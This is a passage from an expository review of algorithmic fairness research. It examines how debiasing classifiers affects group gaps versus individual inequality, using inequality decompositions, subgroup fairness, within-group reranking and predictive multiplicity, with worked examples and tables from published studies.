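To measure individual inequality, Dentcheva and Tian used the label-based rule and the index at alpha = 2, as Speicher and colleagues did. Compared with the plain classifier, CNACR lowered the within-group component by 2.6 per cent when the groups were men and women, and by 5.4 per cent when they were racial groups. Every constraint-based method raised it. Dentcheva and Tian describe the increases as small, but requiring equalised odds between men and women raised the component by about 8 per cent. It was 0.0888 under that constraint and 0.0802 under CNACR, so the plain classifier's figure must have been about 0.0823.

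In a second version of the test, a fifth of the people in the training data had the wrong sex recorded. This weakened the debiasing. For example, the ratio of true positive rates under reductions for equal opportunity dropped from 0.939 to 0.903. The within-group component under equalised odds also dropped, to 0.0859, about 4 per cent above the plain classifier's. A weaker constraint came with a smaller increase in inequality, as one would expect if the constraint caused the increase.

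Their other dataset, ACSPublicCoverage, records whether people have public health insurance. Dentcheva and Tian trained each classifier on 20,000 people from California and tested it on 5,000 from each of eight states, including California. These are the averages over the eight states:

| Method | Ratio of true positive rates, sex | Within-group component, sex | Ratio of true positive rates, race | Within-group component, race |
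|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.9505 | 0.14526 | 0.7474 | 0.14444 |
| CNACR | 0.9672 | 0.12941 | 0.8190 | 0.12942 |
| Covariance constraint | 0.9501 | 0.14563 | 0.7532 | 0.14456 |
| Donini and colleagues | 0.9511 | 0.14549 | – | – |
| Reductions, equal opportunity | 0.9509 | 0.14531 | 0.7368 | 0.14498 |

CNACR narrowed both group gaps and lowered the within-group component by 10 to 11 per cent. The constraint-based methods raised the within-group component by less than 0.4 per cent, but they hardly changed the group gaps either, so these results are weak evidence of how much closing a gap would raise that component. Dentcheva and Tian explain that the groups' coverage rates were already so close in the training data that the constraints had little to correct.

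The effects also varied by state, which the averages don't show. For race, the reductions method raised the ratio of true positive rates in California from 0.737 to 0.776 but lowered it in Massachusetts from 0.758 to 0.688. A constraint that narrows the gap where the model is trained can therefore widen it elsewhere.

Dentcheva and Tian don't report overall inequality. They argue that their other measures already cover the between-group component, but those measures compare true positive rates, and the component compares mean benefits. The formula for the between-group component can still be used to work out how large a change in the gap in mean benefit would reverse each result. On the insurance data, CNACR lowered the within-group component for men and women by 0.0158. Overall inequality could have risen only if CNACR had also created a gap of more than a third of the mean benefit, which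 is very unlikely. For equalised odds on Adult, the within-group component rose by about 0.0065. To offset this, the constraint would have had to remove a gap of at least 23 per cent of the mean benefit, so overall inequality probably rose. Under the covariance constraint on the insurance data, the within-group component rose by only 0.0004. Removing a gap of 5 or 6 per cent would offset that, so overall inequality may not have risen.

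### How a loss of accuracy affects the group criteria

Debiasing can also move unfairness from one group criterion to another. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) derived an equation for this in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. The equation applies to risk scores that are calibrated over the whole population, meaning that 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 have the favourable label, and likewise for every other score.

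Write *Z* for the score, *Y* for the true label and *G* for group membership, coded 0 or 1. Elzayn and Goldin measure two kinds of unfairness. Imbalance, $\delta_B$, is positive if people in group 1 tend to get higher scores than people in group 0 with the same label. Miscalibration, $\delta_C$, is positive if people in group 1 have the favourable label more often than people in group 0 with the same score. Each is an average covariance:

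$$\delta_B = E[\mathrm{Cov}(Z,G\mid Y)], \qquad \delta_C = E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G\mid Z)].$$

The derivation splits covariances in the same way that the law of total variance splits a variance. Splitting the covariance between label and group by score gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G) = \delta_C + \mathrm{Cov}(Z,G),$$

where calibration allows *Z* to replace the average label at each score. Splitting the last term by label gives

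$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,G) = \delta_B + \mathrm{Cov}(E[Z\mid Y],\,E[G\mid Y]).$$

Combining the two equations, and using the fact that *Y* has only two values, leads to

$$\delta_B + \delta_C = \mathrm{MSE}\times\big[P(G=1\mid Y=1)-P(G=1\mid Y=0)\big],$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between score and label. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. The bracket depends only on the data, so an engineer can shrink the budget only by making the scores more accurate.

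Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 applicants, and 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 0 would repay. The bracket is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. These two scores are both calibrated overall:

| Score | MSE | Imbalance | Miscalibration | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 in group 1, 0.4 in group 0 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |

Giving everyone the same score removes the imbalance, but all the unfairness is then miscalibration. Using group membership removes the miscalibration and leaves imbalance as the only unfairness. Total unfairness falls in this case only because the scores are slightly more accurate.

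Both kinds of unfairness in this equation are group criteria, and neither measures inequality among individuals. An imbalance in favour of one group can also offset a miscalibration in the other direction, so a small budget doesn't guarantee that either is small. But the squared error is linked to individual inequality, though Elzayn and Goldin don't discuss the link. If the benefit is the score minus the label plus 1, as Heidari and colleagues defined it for numerical predictions, calibration makes the mean benefit exactly 1. The variance of the benefits is then the MSE, and the index at alpha = 2 is half the MSE. In the table, the indices are 0.125 and 0.120. For calibrated scores on a given dataset, individual inequality therefore rises and falls in proportion to the total budget, even when one of the group criteria moves in the opposite direction.

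Elzayn and Goldin saw this in experiments on COMPAS, where they trained a logistic regression with a penalty on imbalance among people with *Y* = 1 and recalibrated the scores. As they increased the penalty, this imbalance fell, miscalibration grew and the total budget rose because the scores became less accurate. Methods from AIF360 and Fairlearn also tended to improve one group criterion at the expense of another and increase the budget. By the relation above, inequality in the scores' benefits must have risen too. This conclusion doesn't extend to yes-or-no decisions based on the scores, because the index for those decisions also depends on the cut-off.

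### How often did the two measures agree?

The table counts each combination of study, dataset and type of method as one test. For Dentcheva and Tian, it uses the results with correctly recorded groups.

| Test | Group gap | Individual inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Speicher and colleagues: COMPAS, tighter constraint | Narrowed | Rose over part of the range |
| Dentcheva and Tian: Adult, constraints | Narrowed | Rose (within groups) |
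| Dentcheva and Tian: Adult, CNACR | Narrowed | Fell (within groups) |
| Dentcheva and Tian: insurance, constraints | Little change | Little change (within groups) |
| Dentcheva and Tian: insurance, CNACR | Narrowed | Fell (within groups) |
| Elzayn and Goldin: COMPAS, penalty on imbalance | Narrowed | Rose (implied by the squared error) |
| Heidari and colleagues: COMPAS, higher minimum welfare | Narrowed | Fell |
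| Heidari and colleagues: Communities and Crime, higher minimum welfare | Narrowed, then returned (mean prediction) | Fell |
| Jin and colleagues: Adult, tighter cap | Widened | Fell |
| Jin and colleagues: COMPAS, tighter cap | Narrowed | Fell |

Both measures improved in four of these ten tests. They moved in opposite directions in three tests, and in two more they did so over only part of the range. In the remaining test, neither changed much.

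We can't infer from these counts how often a conflict occurs in general. Four of the tests use COMPAS and three use Adult, so the same people appear repeatedly, and none of the tests involves a language model. *Fair for groups, unfair for individuals*, Women in AI's summary of research by Rampisela and colleagues on recommender systems, describes the relationship between group and individual fairness as not well understood in that field either.

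The six tests of methods aimed at groups are the most relevant to debiasing. Individual inequality fell in only two of them, and both used CNACR, which also penalises above-average losses inside each group. In these tests, no method that targeted only the group gap clearly reduced individual inequality. Such a reduction is mathematically possible, so its absence may reflect the small number of methods tested.

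### What could explain the differences?

Accuracy explains part of the pattern. A constraint usually increases a classifier's errors, and under the label-based rule more errors usually mean more inequality. In the Adult test with racial groups, the plain classifier had an F1 score (a standard summary of predictive performance) of 0.781. The covariance constraint and reductions both lowered the score slightly, to 0.780, and raised within-group inequality. CNACR raised the score to 0.789 and lowered within-group inequality.

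But accuracy can't explain the result on the insurance data, where CNACR had a slightly lower average F1 score than the plain classifier (0.668 against 0.670) yet reduced within-group inequality by more than 10 per cent. A change in the mix of errors might explain it. Like the lenders described earlier, a classifier can lower the index under the label-based rule by approving more people, without becoming more accurate. CNACR's penalty on the difference between the two labels could have this effect, because fewer than half of the people in the Californian data have the favourable label, and an ordinary classifier tends to make more of its errors on the rarer label. In 20 runs on the insurance data, Dentcheva and Tian found that raising this penalty from zero to its maximum roughly halved the disparity in true positive rates, while the penalty on differences between groups had almost no effect.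 They don't report the two kinds of error separately, which would show whether the mix changed.

The same mechanism could explain why Heidari and colleagues found that the two measures agreed so closely on COMPAS, since their constraint works by approving more people. If so, part of that agreement comes from a benefit rule that gives higher scores to classifiers that approve more people, and it might disappear under a rule that treats both kinds of error alike.

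Finally, the studies measured different things under similar names. Speicher and colleagues used alpha = 2, Jin and colleagues compared groups at alpha = 1, and Heidari and colleagues used the Atkinson index. The benefit assigned to a false positive also varied, from 1.5 to 2 times that of a correct decision. Changes of this size can reverse the ranking of two classifiers, so some of the disagreement between the studies may come from the choice of index and benefits rather than the debiasing methods.

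## Does a small between-group share mean that group disparity matters little?

The between-group share is the between-group component divided by overall inequality. It is usually small, and it can be small even when one group is three times as likely as another to get a loan. It also depends on how many groups an evaluator compares and how large they are. A small share therefore doesn't show that methods aimed at group gaps deal with only a minor part of unfairness.

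### The share on COMPAS

Speicher and colleagues trained a logistic regression on COMPAS and ranked defendants by their estimated chance of the favourable label. They then varied the cut-off from approving everyone to rejecting everyone, and compared groups defined by gender and race. Overall inequality peaked near 0.6, while the between-group component peaked near 0.01.

Comparing the two peaks exaggerates the contrast. About 55 per cent of the defendants have the favourable label, so a court that rejected everyone would have an index of 0.55/(2 × 0.45), or 0.61. The peak of 0.6 therefore reflects a policy that no court would want. When trained for accuracy, the same model had an index of 0.145. A between-group component of 0.01 would be about 7 per cent of that, compared with 2 per cent of the peak.

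Speicher and colleagues suspected that the share was small because there were far fewer groups than people. To check, they formed groups from every combination of gender, race and age, and the share grew as they combined more attributes. For some groupings, such as gender, the share was also much smaller for a random forest than for the other two classifiers, although all three had similar accuracy and overall inequality.

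### Finer groups never lower the share

Speicher and colleagues proved that crossing one grouping with another never lowers the between-group component (Proposition 3.4). Suppose an evaluator replaces each person's benefit with the mean for their race and gender combined, so that all Black women have one value and all white men another. The inequality of these averaged benefits is the between-group component for the crossed groups. It equals the between-group component for gender alone plus the inequality in averaged benefits that remains within each gender. That remainder cannot be negative, so the crossed component is at least as large as the one for gender. Crossing the groups does not change overall inequality, so the between-group share cannot fall either.

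*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half the population is Black and half white, half of each race is female, and a classifier approves only Black men and white women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50 per cent, as do Black and white people. If the benefit is the decision, the between-group share is zero for both race and gender. But it is 100 per cent for the four groups formed by combining race and gender, because everyone in each group gets the same decision.

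The share always lies between 0 and 100 per cent and can reach either end (Proposition 3.5). It reaches 100 per cent when each person is a separate group, but far fewer groups can be enough. Under the label-based rule, an evaluator could put wrongful refusals in one group, correct decisions in a second and undeserved approvals in a third. Benefits would then be equal within each group, so the share would be 100 per cent.

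Economists had already proved much of this. Shorrocks and Wan (2004), in *Spatial Decomposition of Inequality*, showed that merging two groups never raises the between-group component. Merging replaces the two group means with a common mean, which is an equalising transfer. The result therefore holds for any index that obeys the transfer principle, including the Gini coefficient.

The guarantee applies only when one grouping subdivides the other. In the country studies that Shorrocks and Wan reviewed, dividing households into rural and urban gave an average between-group share of 19.6 per cent. Other geographical divisions averaged about 12 per cent, although they often had many more groups.

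### Why a large gap can give a small share

At alpha = 2, overall inequality and the between-group component are both variances divided by $2\mu^2$. This factor cancels, leaving

$$\frac{I_B}{I} = \frac{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(\mu_g-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Statisticians call this ratio R-squared. It is the proportion of the variance in benefit that a regression on group membership explains, so it is high only if a person's group is a good predictor of the benefit they received.

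The lender with 20 loans approved 15 of 50 applicants in group A (30 per cent) and 5 of 50 in group B (10 per cent). The overall approval rate is 0.2, so the variance of the decisions is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.1, so the variance of the group means is 0.01. The between-group share is therefore 0.01/0.16, or 6.25 per cent. The other 93.75 per cent arises because some people in each group got a loan and others didn't, which is unavoidable when the lender can only approve or reject each applicant.

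For two groups of equal size with selection rates $s_A$ and $s_B$ and an overall rate *s*, the share is

$$\frac{(s_A-s_B)^2}{4s(1-s)}.$$

Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap, to rates of 25 and 15 per cent, cuts the share to 1.6 per cent. Under a US guideline called the 80 per cent rule, a selection rate below four fifths of another group's is evidence of adverse impact. With the same overall rate, selection rates of 22.2 and 17.8 per cent would be at that threshold, and the share would be 0.3 per cent. An evaluator who ignored every share below 1 per cent would therefore ignore some gaps that count as evidence of adverse impact under this rule.

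The choice of alpha matters less here. At alpha = 1, the share for the lender with 20 loans is 8.1 per cent.

### How large a share does chance produce?

Even if a lender ignored group membership completely, the groups' mean benefits would rarely match exactly. Ding and Dasgupta (2016), in *A randomization-based perspective of analysis of variance*, worked out what to expect when a researcher takes a fixed list of outcomes and assigns people to groups at random. For *K* groups and *n* people, the expected between-group sum of squares is (*K* − 1)*s*², where *s*² here is the sample variance. The total sum of squares is always (*n* − 1)*s*². Chance alone therefore gives an expected share of

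$$\frac{K-1}{n-1}.$$

The result holds for any list of outcomes, including zeros and ones. It doesn't depend on the groups' sizes.

Manage, Accorsi and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula for normally distributed data in *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA*, a study of a method biologists use to compare groups of samples. They then simulated 1,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes, randomly assigning the samples to five groups. The simulated between-group shares closely followed the theory, which gives an average of 21 per cent for 20 samples and 4 per cent for 100.

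In the ten-person example with classifiers C1 and C2, dividing the people into three groups at random would give an average between-group share of 2/9, or 22 per cent. C1's share is lower, at 12.5 per cent (0.025 out of 0.2).

Chance matters much less on COMPAS. With six groups and about 1,740 people in a test set, chance alone produces a between-group share of 0.3 per cent. Splitting each group into three age bands would make 18 groups and raise that figure to 1 per cent, so a small part of the growth in the share comes from having more groups.

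An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the expected share and dividing by one minus the expected share, which gives adjusted R-squared. For the lender with 100 applicants, the correction lowers the share from 6.25 to 5.3 per cent.

### Why a small share doesn't settle priorities

Economists have had the same argument about incomes. *The Policy Significance of Inequality Decompositions* (Kanbur, 2003) reports that gender or race usually accounts for less than 15 per cent of inequality. Some economists have drawn policy conclusions from such figures. *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions* (Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues, 2005) cites a study of Malaysia in the 1970s in which ethnic groups accounted for only 15 per cent of income inequality. Its author recommended that the government focus on inequality within ethnic groups rather than between them.

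Kanbur objects that an inequality index gives groups no importance of their own. People may identify with a racial group and care about its average income. A society may also find any income difference due only to race or gender unacceptable, even if it adds little to total inequality.

He also argues that a decomposition is only accounting and doesn't show what any policy would achieve or cost. A government needs to know how much each policy would reduce inequality per dollar spent. A small between-group component might be cheap to remove, while a large within-group component might be very expensive to reduce.

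This second objection also applies to Speicher and colleagues' advice to practitioners. They write that methods aimed only at the between-group component will reduce overall unfairness only when that component is a large part of the total. This would be true if such methods left the within-group component unchanged, but they change individual decisions and so usually affect both components.

In the earlier example with several routes to parity, the between-group component was only 3 per cent of overall inequality. Yet closing the gap could either lower overall inequality by 44 per cent or raise it, depending on which decisions changed, so the share did not predict the effect.

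The split is more useful for comparing methods on the same people with the same groups. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used it on recommender systems in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, where the benefit is how much exposure a provider, such as a seller or musician, gets. On three datasets, they found that methods could have similar overall inequality even though most of it was between groups in some cases and within groups in others. In a case study, this led them to choose a different method from the one they would have chosen using conventional measures. But the result depends on how the evaluator groups providers, for example by catalogue size or by how often users interact with them.

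### Comparing the share with the largest one possible

Elbers and colleagues argue that overall inequality, the usual denominator, is too high a benchmark. It is what the between-group component would be if every household were its own group, so the usual share compares a handful of groups with perhaps millions. They divide instead by the largest between-group component possible given the existing incomes, the number and sizes of the groups, and their ranking by mean income. To calculate it, they sort all incomes, assign the lowest to the poorest group, the next lowest to the second poorest, and so on.

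The lender with 20 loans could have given all of them to group A. The between-group component would then have been 0.5 instead of 0.125, so the actual gap is 25 per cent of the maximum. Income data show how much the denominator can matter:

| Country | Usual share for race or ethnicity | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 38% | over 50% |
| Panama | 17% | 36% |
| Brazil | 16% | 20% |

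Panama and Brazil look alike on the usual measure but very different on the new one.

Elbers and colleagues also considered testing whether chance could explain an observed between-group component. They say such a test almost always rules out chance in practice, so it gives little idea of how much the groups matter.

Another claimed advantage of the new measure can be seen in a country of poor serfs and rich landlords. At first, everyone in a class has the same income, so the usual between-group share and the new measure are both 100 per cent. Luck then spreads incomes out within each class, but the luckiest serf is still poorer than the poorest landlord. The usual share falls even though serfs' opportunities are no better, while the new measure stays at 100 per cent.

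This advantage disappears when the groups' outcomes overlap, as a classifier's usually do. Suppose a lender makes one undeserved approval among ten people in A and one wrongful refusal among ten in B. Under the label-based rule, the usual share is 10 per cent and the new measure is 100 per cent. If the lender then makes one more error of each kind in each group, the group means stay the same, but overall inequality triples. The usual share falls to 3 per cent and the new measure to 11 per cent. Both fall because the lender is making more errors, so an evaluator should report the gap and overall inequality alongside either measure.

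### What happens to small minorities?

For two groups, the between-group component is proportional to the product of their population shares. This product is 0.25 for groups of equal size, 0.21 for a 70/30 split and 0.02 when a minority makes up 2 per cent of the population.

Speicher and colleagues regard their measure's sensitivity to group size as an advantage over ordinary gap measures. But the difference between 0.06 and 0.04 in their 70/30 example comes from the mean benefit. Dividing each figure by overall inequality removes most of the difference, leaving between-group shares of 4.4 and 3.7 per cent.

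The effect is much larger when a minority is very small. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, describe a classifier that selects 80 per cent of a majority and 10 per cent of a minority. If the benefit is the decision, the measures are as follows:

| Minority's share of the population | Gap in selection rate | Between-group share | Share of the maximum |
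|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 49% | 60% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 22% | 74% |
| 2% | 0.7 | 6% | 76% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 3% | 76% |

A member of the minority is equally badly off in every row, but the between-group share falls from about half to almost nothing. Elbers and colleagues' measure doesn't fall, because a small group also lowers the maximum.

### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues proposed a criterion between the two extremes of comparing a few broad groups and comparing every individual. It applies to a large collection of subgroups that an evaluator defines by combining protected attributes such as race, gender and age. For every subgroup *g* in the collection, it requires

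$$P(g)\,\big|P(\hat{y}=1)-P(\hat{y}=1\mid g)\big| \le \gamma,$$

where *P*(*g*) is the subgroup's share of the population and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. In their example, Black women are a quarter of the population and have a selection rate of zero, against 0.5 overall. The left-hand side is 0.125, although it is zero for women and for Black people as a whole. A second version compares false positive rates.

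The collection can't include every possible subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, if it did, one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassifies. They limit the collection to subgroups defined by fairly simple rules, so that a large enough dataset gives reliable estimates for all of them.

Finding a violation can still be hard, because the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. If a simple rule predicts who gets approved better than chance, the people it picks out have an unusual approval rate. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can solve this problem in every case, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. The researchers used such methods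 on the Communities and Crime dataset to train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes.

Subgroup fairness also gives small groups little weight. In the example from Foulds and colleagues, the left-hand side falls from 0.175 when the minority is half the population to 0.007 when it is 1 per cent. A single person among 1,000 can contribute at most 0.001, so the criterion measures almost nothing about individuals. Kearns and colleagues include the weight because a selection rate based on a few people is unreliable. Foulds and colleagues reply that it neglects the minorities who most often face discrimination.

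Their alternative, differential fairness, drops the weight and limits the ratio between any two groups' chances of each decision. In their example, the majority is eight times as likely to be selected, whatever the minority's size. But *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) observes that differential fairness depends only on the best- and worst-performing groups, so a lender could improve its score by approving fewer people in the best-off group. Estimates for small groups also remain unreliable. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes addressing this by adding prior assumptions about the rates, as Foulds and colleagues did, or by using a newer distance measure that needs less data.

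## Who gains and loses within each group when a classifier is debiased?

Ann and Beth belong to the same group and would both repay a loan, but a lender approves only Ann. After debiasing, it approves only Beth. Ann has lost her loan, but every group average and the inequality index stay the same, because they don't depend on which of the two gets the loan.

Swaps like this can affect most applicants at once. Suppose each of two groups has ten applicants, six of whom would repay, and the lender approves three of those six. If a new classifier approves the other three in each group instead, 12 of the 20 applicants get a different decision, but the selection rates, error rates and index don't change. The similarity condition of Dwork and colleagues doesn't reveal these swaps either. If Ann and Beth are alike, approving only Ann breaks the condition as much as approving only Beth. To find out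 who gained and who lost, researchers have to compare each person's score or decision before and after debiasing.

### How much do methods reorder people?

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, compared the scores of an ordinary neural network with the results of seven debiasing methods on five datasets. They measured reordering with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who switch. Identical rankings give 1, and 0 means half of all pairs have switched.

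Four methods produce new scores. Learned fair representations re-encodes people's features to remove information about the group, and the disparate impact remover adjusts each feature so that its values are similar across groups. Adversarial debiasing trains the network against a second model that predicts a person's group, and the meta fair classifier optimises a chosen fairness measure. The other three keep the original scores and change the decisions. Threshold optimisation sets a separate cut-off for each group, reject option classification flips the least certain decisions, and equalised odds post-processing is Hardt and colleagues' lottery.

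These are the results on the Adult census data, with women and men as the groups:

| Method | Tau, women | Tau, men | AUC, women | AUC, men | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1 | 1 | 0.811 | 0.826 | 24.7% |
| Learned fair representations | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.501 | 0.508 | 0.5% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.726 | 0.761 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 17.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.780 | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.843 | 16.1% |
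| Meta fair classifier | 0.640 | 0.663 | 0.789 | 0.816 | 17.8% |
| Threshold optimisation | 1 | 1 | 0.811 | 0.826 | 16.7% |
| Reject option | 1 | 1 | 0.811 | 0.826 | 39.3% |
| Equalised odds post-processing | 1 | 1 | 0.811 | 0.826 | 15.1% |

AUC is the chance that a random person with a favourable label scores higher than a random person with an unfavourable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Under learned fair representations, the order within each sex was essentially random, yet the AUC for men and women together was 0.623. The accuracy above 0.5 must therefore come from comparisons between men and women. This means the method kept some of the information about sex that it was supposed to remove, while losing nearly all the information that could rank people of the same sex.

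Goethals and colleagues point out that the tau of 1 for equalised odds post-processing is misleading. The scores don't change, but the method flips the decisions of randomly selected people. Someone with a very high score can lose a favourable decision while someone in the same group with a lower score keeps theirs.

Some of the reordering in the table may not be due to debiasing. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points would also rank people somewhat differently, and Goethals and colleagues don't report by how much. One of their more dramatic results probably isn't reranking. On a dataset of law students, the meta fair classifier had an AUC of 0.122, which they describe as a complete reversal. Inverting its scores would give 0.878, almost the same as the original network's 0.882, so the code may have swapped the two labels.

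A separate problem is that the methods selected between 0.5 and 39.3 per cent of people on the same data (last column of the table), although 23.9 per cent have the favourable label. The method called learned fair representations nearly achieved demographic parity by rejecting almost everyone, and on a Dutch census dataset by accepting everyone. If the benefit is the decision, the inequality index at alpha = 2 would be 99.5 at the lowest selection rate and 0.8 at the highest. An employer with a fixed number of jobs could use neither classifier as it stands. Goethals and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how well methods rank people within each group, then setting cut-offs to fit the number of places.

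### When is reranking justified?

Reordering people isn't always a fault, because the original order may have been wrong. Goethals and colleagues prove a theorem about when this is so. Each person has a fair probability *p* of the favourable label, but the data are biased, so even the best model trained on them gives a different score, *S*.

In one example, women earn 10 per cent less than equally educated men, and the model gives a woman a score *S* that is 0.9 times that of an equally educated man. Selecting everyone with *p* above 0.5 is then the same as selecting men with *S* above 0.5 and women with *S* above 0.45. The women's scores are too low but rank the women correctly, so a separate cut-off for each sex fixes the problem completely.

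Suppose instead that the bias affects only married women and lowers their scores by 20 per cent. A married woman with a *p* of 0.6 scores 0.48, and an unmarried woman with a *p* of 0.55 scores 0.55. No cut-off for women can select the married woman without also selecting the unmarried one, so a fair method has to rerank them.

The theorem generalises these two cases. Separate cut-offs on *S* for each group can reproduce every optimal decision rule based on *p* if and only if *S* ranks the members of each group in the same order as *p*. One direction of the proof works like the example of the married woman. If *S* ranks two types of people in a group the wrong way round, no cut-off on *S* can make the same selection as a cut-off on *p* that falls between them. Conversely, if the order is right, every cut-off on *p* corresponds to some cut-off on *S*.

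An engineer who reranks people within a group therefore needs to believe that the data are biased within that group as well as between groups. Goethals and colleagues conclude that without this belief, there is no practical reason to use anything other than a separate cut-off for each group. They observe that many methods rerank people without assuming any bias within groups.

That conclusion is too strong for real classifiers, because the theorem assumes that *S* comes from the best possible model. The network in the experiment was not the best possible model, since adversarial debiasing and the disparate impact remover both raised the AUC for women and for men. Some of the reranking by these methods must have corrected ordinary prediction errors. Separate cut-offs may also be unlawful, or impossible if the lender doesn't know who belongs to which group.

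Debiasing may correct bias within a group when it reranks the members, but anyone who defends it on this ground needs independent evidence of that bias. The theorem allows for such a correction, and a lower AUC wouldn't disprove it, because the labels used to calculate the AUC could have the same bias. However, a method that aims only to close a gap between groups has no information about which members of a group are misjudged in the data. An almost random order, like the one learned fair representations produced on Adult, corrects the original ranking only if that ranking was no better than chance.

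### Do different methods change the same people?

In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary neural network on each of five datasets, then applied several debiasing methods, tuned to reach similar accuracy and similar group gaps. For each method, they listed the people for whom the decision differed from the original network's. On every dataset, fewer than 9 per cent of the people on at least one list were on all of them. For the demographic parity methods on a credit dataset, the share was below 2 per cent.

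These figures exaggerate the disagreement between the methods, because a person counts as an overlap only if all the methods changed their decision. In the credit data, one method changed decisions for 0.42 per cent of people and another for 18.41 per cent, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2.3 per cent even if the second method had affected everyone the first did. On Adult, the same calculation allows an overlap of up to 45 per cent, so the low figure there does show that the methods changed decisions for largely different people.

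Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. These are the results on Adult for demographic parity, as percentages of everyone in the test data:

| Method | Changed in an average run | Changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option | 11.17 | 11.17 |
| Threshold optimisation | 8.57 | 8.49 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.55 | 4.15 |
| Learned fair representations | 11.66 | 2.40 |
| Reductions | 18.89 | 0.06 |

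The methods that adjust decisions after training changed the decisions of almost the same people in every run. Under reductions, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, almost nobody had their decision changed in every one of the ten runs. This instability depends on the data. On COMPAS, reductions changed the decisions of 31.12 per cent of people in an average run, and 29.70 per cent of people had their decision changed in all ten.

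Many of the changes didn't help to close the gap. On Adult, more than 37 per cent of the changes under reductions, and 15 per cent under learned fair representations, gave a man a favourable decision or took one away from a woman. Krco and colleagues allow that some of these may be side effects of keeping the model accurate. In their view, methods that adjust decisions after training change fewer people's decisions on every dataset, but their own figures show that one such method, the reject option, changed 47.66 per cent of people's decisions on the Dutch census data, far more than any other method.

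Krco and colleagues looked for features that distinguish the people whom different methods affect. On the Adult dataset, learned fair representations and adversarial debiasing changed decisions for different groups of women, distinguished by marital status and education. When the researchers retrained the models, other features were important, so an engineer couldn't use the results to predict who would be affected next time.

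A method can also favour the wrong group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested methods that adjust a finished model's decisions, here those of early warning software for students. Two identified the disadvantaged group by size, and one of these directed favourable corrections towards the smaller group. But a small group can be privileged, and such corrections would then add to its advantage.

### Why can a fairness constraint make decisions more arbitrary?

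Predictive multiplicity occurs when many equally accurate models give different decisions to the same person. An applicant rejected by one model can reasonably complain if an equally good model would have approved them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites an earlier name for this problem, a "crisis of justifiability".

A fairness constraint can increase the disagreement, even though it rules out some models. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. A lender approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off, and a cut-off of 0 makes the fewest errors. At that cut-off, the average gap in true and false positive rates is 0.15. If the lender must keep the gap to 0.1 or less, 0 is no longer allowed, and two other cut-offs tie for the fewest errors among those still allowed. Many people score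 between these two, and they would get a loan under the lower cut-off but not the higher one. This can happen because, as an earlier example showed, the gap doesn't always rise or fall steadily with the cut-off.

Long and colleagues also prove that equal accuracy across groups places no useful limit on disagreement between models. Suppose ten models each misclassify 10 per cent of the people in every group. All ten satisfy the criterion, but if no two of them misclassify the same person, every person gets the wrong decision from exactly one model.

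That is a worst case, so the experiments matter more. Long and colleagues trained ten classifiers on the same data, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices), and then debiased each one. On data about American high school students, the original random forests mostly agreed. After debiasing, predictions were still consistent for about half the students, but for about 20 per cent they were comparable to a coin toss. On Brazilian exam data, debiasing cut the average gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67 to 66 per cent, so an evaluator who saw only those figures would have judged it a clear success. Under two of the methods, the scores became more stable for half the students and much less stable for the rest.

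Not every method had this effect, as classifiers debiased with a method called Leveraging agreed on 90 per cent of the sample. Strict and loose constraints produced about the same amount of disagreement, and both produced more than there was without debiasing. This suggests that much of the arbitrariness came from how the method works rather than how far it closed the gap.

As a remedy, Long and colleagues average the scores of several debiased models. They prove that the chance of two such averages differing by at least $\nu$ for a given person is at most

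$$4e^{-\nu^2 m/2},$$

where *m* is the number of equally weighted models in each average. The guarantee is weak for small numbers of models. To keep the chance of a difference of 0.2 below 5 per cent, the formula requires about 220 models, and for 30 models it gives a limit above 1, which means nothing. In practice, averaging worked much better than that. Scores became as stable as the original classifiers' with 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data.

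The average kept the group gap low in these experiments, but Long and colleagues couldn't prove that it always would. Training so many copies is also impractical for large models. Singh and Castillo object in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) that an average of many models is harder to interpret than a single model.

Singh and Castillo got a more reassuring result using records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons. They built simple scoring models to predict reoffending and searched for accurate ones with small gaps in error rates. Models with similar accuracy and similar gaps agreed substantially more often than they would in the worst case. Each model was a weighted sum in which each risk factor could only raise the score, and these restrictions may have left less room for disagreement than random forests do.

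### Fewer cases of discrimination, but worse ones

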